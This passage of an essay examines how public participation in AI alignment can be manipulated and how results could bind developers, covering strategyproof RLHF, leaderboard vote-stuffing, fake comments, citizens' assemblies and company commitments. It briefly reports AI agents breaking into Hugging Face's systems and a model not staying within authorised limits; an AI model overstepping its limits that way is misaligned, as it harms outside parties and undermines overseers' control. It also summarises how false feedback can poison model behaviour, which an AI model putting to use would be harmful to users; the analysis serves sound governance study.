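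The disability principle in Claude's constitution does fairly well on this list. Participants wrote three similar statements about people with disabilities, none of which was a seed statement, and staff merged them into one public principle. The experimental model then showed less bias on disability, and Anthropic publicly credited the research when it added a principle for Claude 3. But nobody asked participants to approve the merged wording, and the bias test measured stereotypes, whereas participants had asked for a chatbot that was accessible and adaptable to disabled people.

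## Detecting manipulation by participants and organisers

A rule may not reflect what people want even if an outsider can trace it back to participants' votes. Some participants may have voted tactically or under several names, and the organisers may have chosen the questions to favour a particular result.

### Why tactical voting is hard to rule out

In the 40/35/25 profile, declining to discuss basic income wins a plurality vote. But the 35 people who want the chatbot to argue for a side prefer a summary to a refusal. If they vote for the summary instead, it wins by 60 to 40.

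No ordinary voting rule entirely prevents people from gaining by submitting a false ranking. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better that way. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) separately proved that if at least three options can win and people may submit any ranking, the only strategyproof way to pick a single winner is dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

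The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover a vote between two options, where a simple majority is strategyproof. It also doesn't cover options on a scale if everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In the earlier vote on delaying a release, the average answer was 12.3 months and the median was six. If the 45 people who wanted 24 months claim to want 50, the average rises to exactly 24, but the median stays at six.

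The theorem also doesn't show how often voters gain by lying. The 35 people needed to know roughly how everyone else would vote, and in this case their tactics helped the option that beats both others head to head.

### What one rater can gain by exaggerating

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to preference training. In one of their examples, put here in terms of detail and warmth, Ann cares only about detail and Bob only about warmth. The developer estimates how much each of them values each quality and picks the answer with the higher total benefit:

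| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if Ann exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Bob are both honest, A wins and Ann gets a benefit of 0.5. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported benefit from A falls to zero, B wins, and she gets 0.75 while Bob gets nothing. Raters submit choices rather than numbers, so she would do this by favouring the colder of two equally detailed answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whoever is worst off, has the same weakness, because a rater can pretend to be worse off than they are.

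If the answer with the highest total score wins, one dishonest rater can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose nine of ten raters each get 1 point of benefit from a clear answer. The tenth gets nothing from it, but gets 0.01 from an answer full of emoji that is useless to everyone else. If the tenth claims that the emoji answer is worth 10 points, it wins by 10 to 9, and the true total benefit falls from 9 to 0.01. A limit of 1 point per person would prevent this, but it would also undercount anyone who really did have ten times as much at stake.

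### Rules that resist, and what they cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit. Drawing one person at random and adopting their favourite answer is strategyproof, because the person drawn can only lose by naming something else. Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. The draw produces a total benefit of 1, while the shared second choice would produce nearly 10.

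One proposed defence against manipulation is to use the median of the raters' weights for each quality instead of the average. Suppose five raters' weights for warmth are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. If one of the people at 0 claims −100, the average falls from 0.6 to −19.4, but the median stays at 1. The method is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate the weights from people's choices. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when everyone supplies four times as many comparisons.

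The guarantee holds only if the developer can change each quality without changing the others. Ann's case doesn't meet this condition, because the more detailed answer is also the colder one. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three people have a weight of 0.1 for warmth and two have a weight of −1, the median favours warmth even though the total is −1.7.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a more hopeful result about ordinary preference training. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, and the training questions resemble those that users later ask, the trained model behaves on average as if it picked a random rater for each question and followed that person's choice. A rater then gains nothing by lying, provided each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features. This protection probably disappears if the developer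 then pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer, because a few false votes can change what almost every user sees.

Picking raters at random also makes the outcome worse, and in the worst case the loss has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a few people feel strongly and a large majority feels weakly the other way. On four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because opinions rarely divided like that.

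Developers can test a rule before adopting it by searching for lies that would benefit the participant who tells them. In their discussion of automated auctions, An and Du warn that a weak search can miss such lies, so a rule that passes may still fail against a more determined participant.

### How far a group can move a ranking

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far tactical votes could raise a model's rank on LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. They added as many as 10,000 false votes to about 100,000 real ones on 55 AI models, trying to promote each model in turn. Some models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

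Some of these votes were on pairs that didn't include the promoted model. The leaderboard's formula behaves like the Borda count, so a vote for a weak model over a strong rival lowers the rival's score and helps the other models ranked near it.

Fleisig and colleagues did not interfere with the live site, and their main results assume that voters can tell which anonymous models they are judging. The number of votes needed to move a leaderboard grows in proportion to its size. On LMArena's main text ranking, which has over 5 million votes, 2 per cent would be over 100,000 votes.

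False feedback can also affect the models themselves. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that feedback on only a few hundred examples, given with ordinary user access, could measurably change a model's behaviour for everyone.

### Fake participants

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million in favour, using real people's names.

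Many fake comments of that period were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but language models can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used one to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of those the government received, until he withdrew them. When he asked people to tell the generated comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

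An AI-written comment can express a real person's view. Someone who writes badly may ask a chatbot to put their opinion into words, and organisers who threw out every such comment would exclude people with little education or English. Organisers need to know whether each comment expresses a real person's view, and whether that person has sent only one.

Rules that protect minorities may be especially easy to exploit. Suppose 100 people vote on a statement in Polis, in two opinion groups of 50, and 45 people in each group agree with it. Its group-aware consensus score is 0.78. If somebody adds 20 fake accounts that always vote alike, the software may treat them as a third group. If it does, and all 20 disagree with the statement, the score falls to 0.04, although 75 per cent of accounts still agree with it.

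Choosing participants by lottery is a good defence against organised campaigns because people can't invite themselves. If organisers invite 20,000 people at random from a country of 20 million, a campaign with 1,000 committed supporters can expect one of them to get an invitation. An open consultation can check identities instead, but that may deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees criticising their company.

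### Choosing the questions and the options

Organisers can influence a result without any false votes. In the 40/35/25 profile, a summary beats both other options, but an organiser who wants the chatbot to argue can leave the summary off the ballot. Arguing then beats declining by 60 to 40, and the organiser can truthfully report a clear majority. In the 34/33/33 cycle, where each option loses to one of the others, an organiser can get any of the three results by choosing which option to leave out.

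An organiser can also manipulate a result by adding near-copies of options that lose to the favoured one and beat its rivals. Near-copies can change a result by accident too. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 19th place to 4th by adding ten copies of another model. Even without cheating, including or excluding one developer's models shifted others by up to four places.

Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that politicians there have successfully run extra candidates as a tactic. Nauru's variant gives less weight to lower places on a ballot, and the same tactic seems to work far less well there. When Fleisig and colleagues adapted this variant to the leaderboard, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight. But the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the variant mainly stops the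 most extreme cases.

The choice of prompts can also change the result. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer a cautious answer to medical questions, but only 40 per cent prefer one to political questions. With equal numbers of each, cautious answers win with 55 per cent of the votes. If four-fifths of the prompts are political, they lose with 46 per cent. In the leaderboard data, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th when Fleisig and colleagues added votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. The added votes were copies of real ones, so no voter had lied.

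This makes slanted prompts hard to detect from the votes alone. Counting each topic equally helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as a topic.

### How much discretion written principles leave

Organisers also interpret participants' answers, as staff did when they drafted rules in the two company trials. They still have discretion after everyone has agreed on the text. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate, and the agreed principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to avoid causing anxiety. A list of possible illnesses is accurate but alarming, while a gentle suggestion to see a doctor leaves out most of the information. Which answer is better depends on how someone ranks the principles.

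In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses, mostly with safety in mind. They had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, or whether there was no clear difference. The principles were the seed statements from Anthropic's 2023 trial.

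In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. If the same were true of requests to a chatbot, whoever ranked the principles would decide which response was given to that share of them. In the other pairs, either none of the principles favoured a response or all those that did favoured the same one. Where the principles agreed, people chose the other response 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and between 14 and 20 per cent in the other, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality.

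Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The people who made them had never seen the 21 principles, and "agreement" could mean that one principle favoured a response while the other 20 favoured neither. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When it acted as a rater, its choices went against the principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but this shows only that they matched its own judgments.

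The finding on conflicts between principles is stronger, and it applies to models as well as people. Buyl and colleagues worked out how each rater or model ranked the principles when the principles conflicted. In the first dataset, two reward models trained on the human choices put 14 and 21 per cent of pairs of principles in a different order from the human raters. For the chatbots trained with those reward models, the figures were 71 and 44 per cent, slightly higher than before the training. However, one of the chatbots went against the principles about two-thirds of the time when they agreed with each other, so it may have been bad at comparing responses.

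Judges face similar conflicts between principles, but they usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. A developer could likewise publish a sample of conflicts, along with which principle took priority in each and why. It could also ask participants to decide some of the conflicts.

### When participation is publicity

A consultation can avoid all these faults and still serve mainly to make a company look good. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) illustrates the distinction. People do unpaid work when a company trains a model on their data without asking, and they are consulted when they attend a one-off focus group. Participation as justice requires a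 lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether a model should exist.

On this scale, Meta's forums and the trials at Anthropic and OpenAI are consultations. Participants could comment on how a chatbot should behave but not on whether the company should build it.

Companies have gained more from participation than participants did before. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American firms involved office workers in designing office technology. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the aim was to make better products more cheaply, and the process was very unlikely to give the workers any power.

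Organisers can reply that early trials have to be small and advisory. Nobody knew in 2023 whether a model could learn from a constitution the public had helped write, and a company that had promised to release the resulting model would have had to release a chatbot that refused to tell ghost stories. This is a good defence of a first trial, but it gets weaker each year if later trials give participants no more influence, and it doesn't excuse publicity that makes an experiment sound like a public decision. A company that plans to go further can say beforehand what result would lead it to let participants make a real decision, and by when.

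An independent host helps only if it is free to publish results that embarrass the company paying it. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies the "brokers" who run such exercises and have to manage the difference in power between developers and participants. The brokers' contracts should let them publish everything they find.

### Signs and remedies

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
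|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated answers | The result changes when no one person can have much influence | A median or a limit on each person's score |
| Fake participants | Many accounts join at once and vote almost identically | Invitations by lottery, or identity checks |
| Slanted prompts | The result changes when every topic counts equally | A published question set, with the reasons for choosing it |
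| A missing option | Participants keep asking for an answer that isn't on offer | Room for participants to add options, and a list of those rejected |
| A slanted briefing | Groups with a briefing from critics reach a different result | An independent host |
| A convenient voting rule | The winner changes under other reasonable rules | Released data and re-analysis under several rules |
| Misused discretion | Participants dislike behaviour that the company justifies with their principles | Participants' approval of the final text, with examples of what it would change |
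| Publicity | Announcements give the number of participants but no decision they changed | A promise, made beforehand, about what the results will decide |

None of these signs proves manipulation. Members of a church or a trade union may honestly join on the same day and vote alike, so organisers should publish the results with and without suspicious accounts instead of quietly deleting those accounts. If another voting rule would produce a different winner, the public may just be divided, but the company should still have to explain why it chose its rule.

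Publishing the questions and the voting rule early makes it harder for organisers to cheat but gives a campaign time to coordinate its votes. The organisers could instead deposit both with an independent host before recruiting anyone, and have the host publish them when voting closes. Participants would then know less about how the organisers will count their answers, which is acceptable for a survey of opinions but not for a binding vote.

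## Giving the result force over developers and governments

A binding vote also needs somebody who has to carry out the result. In 2026 AI companies made some of their most important decisions without one. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

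These may all have been good decisions, but nothing in the accounts suggests that an assembly, a consultation or a public vote could have changed them. The companies also decide when a pause ends. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, September 2026).

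The US government left the pace of AI development to the companies, even though most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece from the campaign group Eumans, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that regulation covering every leading American developer would work best. According to the piece, President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his science adviser, David Sacks, told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*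 (September 2026).

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They call it the Democracy Levels and modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The organisation can be a company or a regulator. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people:

| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
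|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a method it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly's rules take effect unless they prove infeasible |
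| L4 | Also starts automatically | A binding process begins under stated conditions, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Also governs itself | Democratic bodies decide when and how to hold such processes |

A company can reject an L1 recommendation by doing nothing, but an L2 recommendation takes effect unless the company acts to stop it. Participants at L2 therefore have to write a text that the company can use as it stands, which is harder than listing priorities.

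A company can give an assembly different levels of power over different decisions, for example L2 over releases and L4 over the company's behaviour document. It can also limit how long a decision binds it, such as for two years or until a model passes a particular test.

Ovadya and colleagues grade Anthropic's 2023 trial and Meta's forums and Oversight Board. The other grades below apply their definitions to more recent cases:

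| Process | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 pauses and the shelved release | L0 | The companies decided alone |
| The White House accord | L0 | No public process gained a say in what the companies do |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | Between L0 and L1 | The public's rules shaped a research model, and one of them reached Claude |
| Meta's Community Forums | L1 | They informed Meta's policies and products |
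| OpenAI's collective alignment study | L1 | Staff chose which proposals to adopt after seeing them |
| Engaged California | L1 | Residents supplied priorities, and state agencies decide what is practicable |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | L4 | It regularly makes binding decisions |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on general policy | L1 | Its opinions are advisory |

A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland is harder to classify, because the university centre that organised it had no power over governments or companies to give it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens took part in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. The assembly reaches L1 only if a government or company uses the proposals.

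Anthropic could have run its trial at L2 without changing what participants did. It would have needed to decide beforehand how to merge, reword and reject their statements. A promise to adopt the result would have made the trial L3.

The Oversight Board has the most power of these bodies, but Meta didn't design it to represent its users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its power, on 13 dimensions that include how informed participants are, how well the process resists manipulation, and whether the organisation can bind itself. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can commit everyone to a bad decision.

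A high level also means little if the decision is trivial. A binding vote on a chatbot's name would be L3, while a consultation on whether to train a dangerous model would be L1. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that safety thresholds for releasing more capable models may deserve a democratic decision, because the effects are large and hard to opt out of.

### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Their argument is about trust between rivals:

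1. Companies and governments would do better with a shared slowdown than with a race that might ruin everyone.
2. They race because each fears that the others won't slow down.
3. They therefore need assurance about each other, which requires verification and a witness that every side believes.
4. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company or a rival government.
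5. An assembly that belongs to none of them could help to fill the gap.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Suppose a country gets 10 points if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races, whatever the rival does. If the country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 5 points on average, so it races. At 70 per cent, slowing down is worth 7 points, so it slows down. Better evidence about the rival can therefore change the country's decision.

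If racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 12 points instead of 6, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and no assurance that the rival will slow down can change that. Landemore and Tang think that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. A government that expects the lead to be permanent may disagree, and the proposal depends on persuading it.

The assembly would also need help with verification, because ordinary citizens can't tell from a visit to a data centre what a company is training there. They could choose the inspectors and set the thresholds, but the US and Chinese governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

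Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), gives a fuller plan for a worldwide process. Its subject is broader than pace, since people would say what they want AI to do and what it should never do:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people, and AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
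3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the text.

The United Nations would convene the global assembly so that companies would not own a process they had started. The first stage is technically realistic, because in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

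Landemore admits that the people who use chatbots may not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers aren't neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. That is true, but women waited a very long time for the correction. The later stages of her proposal are a better answer, if they take place.

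The resulting text would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation rather than courts. Landemore adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. This would put much less pressure on the United States than on a small country, because a coalition without the United States would have fewer advanced chips and models to withhold.

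An older proposal, by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, would bind one company more directly. According to Democracy Without Borders, they suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the board with the assembly. If the assembly had the board's legal authority, it could order managers to stop a training run. But it would have no power over OpenAI's competitors, and somebody would still have to do the rest of the board's work.

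### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. It would have 100 randomly selected members who together represent the country. They would spend three months learning about AI, then serve for two years.

The council would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates proposed by others. AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations could submit candidates, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test how models behave under each constitution and could recall the council if new capabilities made one inadequate.

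Companies could ignore all three, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one. Frazier expects few to give up that income. He also expects private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, so the council's influence could spread beyond government.

If the government adopted this plan, the council would be close to L4 for federal purchasing, because a new council would start every two years and its choice would determine which models qualified. The council would have no direct power over a company that didn't want the contracts. If a company expected to make $300 million from federal sales but lose $500 million elsewhere by adopting a stricter constitution, it would do better to opt out.

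Letting companies choose among three constitutions could also let a minority of the council set the standard for the whole industry. Suppose 70 council members want to ban unrequested political persuasion and 30 want to allow it. If the council selects documents that reflect both views, at least one will allow persuasion, and every company can adopt that one. A council that considers a rule essential should therefore require it in all three documents.

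The people who submit constitutions and compile the council's training material would also have a lot of influence. Companies could afford to submit several polished constitutions, whereas a public group would first have to collect signatures. Frazier wants experts from government and industry to compile the training material, so the council might never hear from the industry's critics.

Frazier prefers a new body because many Americans distrust Congress and Meta's earlier experiments disappointed him. When Meta was still called Facebook, it let users vote on some of its policies, but too few did. He considers its Oversight Board too elite and too small for its caseload. A council chosen by lottery avoids the turnout problem. The council wouldn't have affected the pauses of 2026, though, because a constitution governs how a model behaves, not when a company trains or releases it.

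### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring the public into the UN's discussions. It aims to make local community assemblies and a global deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, one of its supporters, acts as interim secretariat. In September 2026 the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies, so who would sit in them was largely undecided.

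Its main target is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that a UN panel of 40 researchers supplies the evidence, and the Dialogue is supposed to turn that evidence into direction for policymakers. Citizens could add what the researchers can't determine, such as how much risk people will accept in return for better medicine.

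The campaign argues that participation builds legitimacy, makes capture by special interests harder and overcomes political gridlock, according to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council. The claim about capture is plausible, since people chosen by lottery are harder to lobby. The claim about gridlock is less convincing for AI, because American and Chinese officials can agree that an assembly did excellent work and still refuse to slow down.

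This would be an L1 process at best, and its advice wouldn't bind a developer until a state turned it into law. The process could also fail before the advice reached any state. If 500 community assemblies each made ten recommendations, someone would have to reduce the 5,000 recommendations to a few pages for diplomats, and would have as much discretion as staff had in the company trials.

Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a permanent world assembly, initially to discuss climate change.

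The next opportunity may come soon. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The summit was never meant to negotiate formal rules, according to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* (2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. If states start work on a framework, an assembly would need to report before they finish the draft.

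### Legislation and regulators

Unlike any of these new bodies, a legislature can already make a company obey. Voters choose its members, it can set its own agenda, and a regulator can enforce its laws with fines or by keeping a product off the market. At the Barbados summit, Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, argued that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) also reports that President Macron of France suggested requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they may sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call.

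Governments can bind foreign companies by setting conditions on market access, without the consent of anyone abroad. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and a safety rule there would cost it 2 per cent, it will probably comply. But such a rule controls what the company sells in Europe, and has less effect on a model it trains elsewhere and uses only internally.

Legislatures may also refuse to act, as the American response to Amodei shows, or take so long to write a law that it is out of date when it passes. A legislature that knows little about AI may leave the important value choices to a regulator, which may leave them to the companies.

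A law could require a regulator to put its proposed risk limits to a randomly selected assembly, then either adopt the assembly's version or explain to parliament why it hasn't. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) covers partial precedents in Canada, where assemblies recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, and in Paris, where collaborative drafting helped turn the permanent citizens' assembly's recommendations into action. This arrangement seems more promising than an assembly without a legislature, because the legislature supplies legal force and remains answerable to voters.

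### Objections to public control

One objection to a world assembly is that the world has no electorate. Ovadya and colleagues reply that assemblies chosen by lottery can work for a population of any size, even where governments keep poor records of who lives there. That answers the practical problem, but drawing a sample of people doesn't give it a mandate from the rest. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population, there would be about 42 Americans and seven Kenyans. Barbados would get a seat roughly once in every 30 draws, and its citizens never agreed to let people from other countries decide for them. The objection therefore rules out a world assembly that claims to bind everyone on its own authority, but not one that advises states or one whose decisions states have agreed by treaty to follow.

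Some decisions about AI are also too urgent for a public debate. If a company's agents are attacking an outside system, the response shouldn't wait for an assembly of 100 people to be briefed. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a good answer. An assembly can set limits on what officials may do before any emergency, and another can review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide that a developer must halt a training run within an hour of such an attack and may not restart it until outside evaluators agree, so the developer could act immediately. This won't work for emergencies that nobody imagined, so the rules should also say who decides in those cases and how soon their authority expires.

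Some of the relevant information is secret, often for good reasons. For example, a company can't safely show a thousand participants how its model breaks into a bank's systems. Participants need to know how likely an attack is, how much damage it could do and what would be lost through a delay, but they rarely need to know the method. Evaluators with access to the company's systems could answer those questions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access. But participants couldn't check the answers, so a biased evaluator could decide the result. Letting the assembly choose the evaluators would help, as would having two teams with different views of the risks examine the same evidence. Where even the existence of a capability has to stay secret, the decision probably belongs to a legislative committee with security clearance.

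The objection about rivals abroad is the hardest to answer for decisions about pace. Amodei writes that democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. Suppose that lead is eight months and an assembly votes for a twelve-month delay. On his view, the last four months would hand the lead to China, whose companies the assembly can't bind. The assembly could instead vote for an eight-month delay, plus another four months if inspectors confirm that Chinese developers have slowed down too. This would give China something to gain from an agreement, though it wouldn't guarantee one. The objection doesn't apply to most questions about a chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it should stay neutral on abortion, because the answers don't affect whether American companies fall behind China.

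Voters can't remove members of an assembly who decide badly. Nobody elected the executives who make these decisions now, so an assembly might be an improvement, but that doesn't make it accountable. Short terms, published reasons and a narrow task would limit the damage from a bad decision. If a legislature could overrule the assembly, voters could hold legislators responsible for letting a bad decision stand.

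A related but less discussed weakness is that an assembly's members disperse when it ends, so a company that breaks its promise a year later may face no organised opposition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should instead study democratic publics that endure. Parties, trade unions and consumer groups still exist after the final session, so organisers should involve them early enough that they will defend the result.

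### What to promise before asking

A developer doesn't have to wait for a law or a world assembly before giving the public some power. It can bind itself on one decision. Suppose it wants an assembly to decide whether its chatbot may take a political side when a user asks. Before inviting anyone, it should publish four commitments:

- *Scope.* The company states which decision is open, for which products and for how long. "How should our chatbot handle politics?" is too vague to bind anyone. "May it take a side on request, in all our consumer products, for the next two years?" is a question that an assembly can settle.
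- *Deadline.* The company names the day by which it will respond and what happens if it doesn't. It could promise, for example, that the assembly's rule will take effect after 60 days unless it has published a valid refusal.
- *Duty to answer.* The company replies to every recommendation in public. If it accepts one, it publishes the old and new wording and the first model trained on the new rule. If it refuses, it gives its reasons to the participants, who may respond.
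- *Grounds for refusal.* The company lists every reason it may use. It might include illegality, a violation of somebody's rights, a serious danger that outside evaluators have confirmed, and proof that training can't produce the behaviour. If cost is a reason, the company should give a figure, such as 1 per cent of annual revenue.

The grounds for refusal need the most careful wording, because a single vague phrase, such as "impractical", can let a company avoid the other three commitments. Someone outside the company should therefore judge whether each refusal fits the listed grounds.

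In OpenAI's collective alignment study, the company turned down participants' wish for tailored political content because it feared mass persuasion. If it had named that danger beforehand, participants could have discussed it and perhaps proposed a limit, such as allowing one speech for one user but not thousands of versions for a campaign.

New managers may drop a public promise their company has made. Ovadya and colleagues therefore distinguish a company's commitment to a decision from its legal and technical ability to bind itself. A company could sign a contract that lets the assembly's independent host go to court, or write the commitment into its charter so that managers can't quietly remove it.

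A developer could make the same four commitments about its next pause in training. An assembly would decide in advance what the company must show before it resumes, and outside evaluators would check whether it had done so. The company could no longer resume just because it was confident in its own safeguards.
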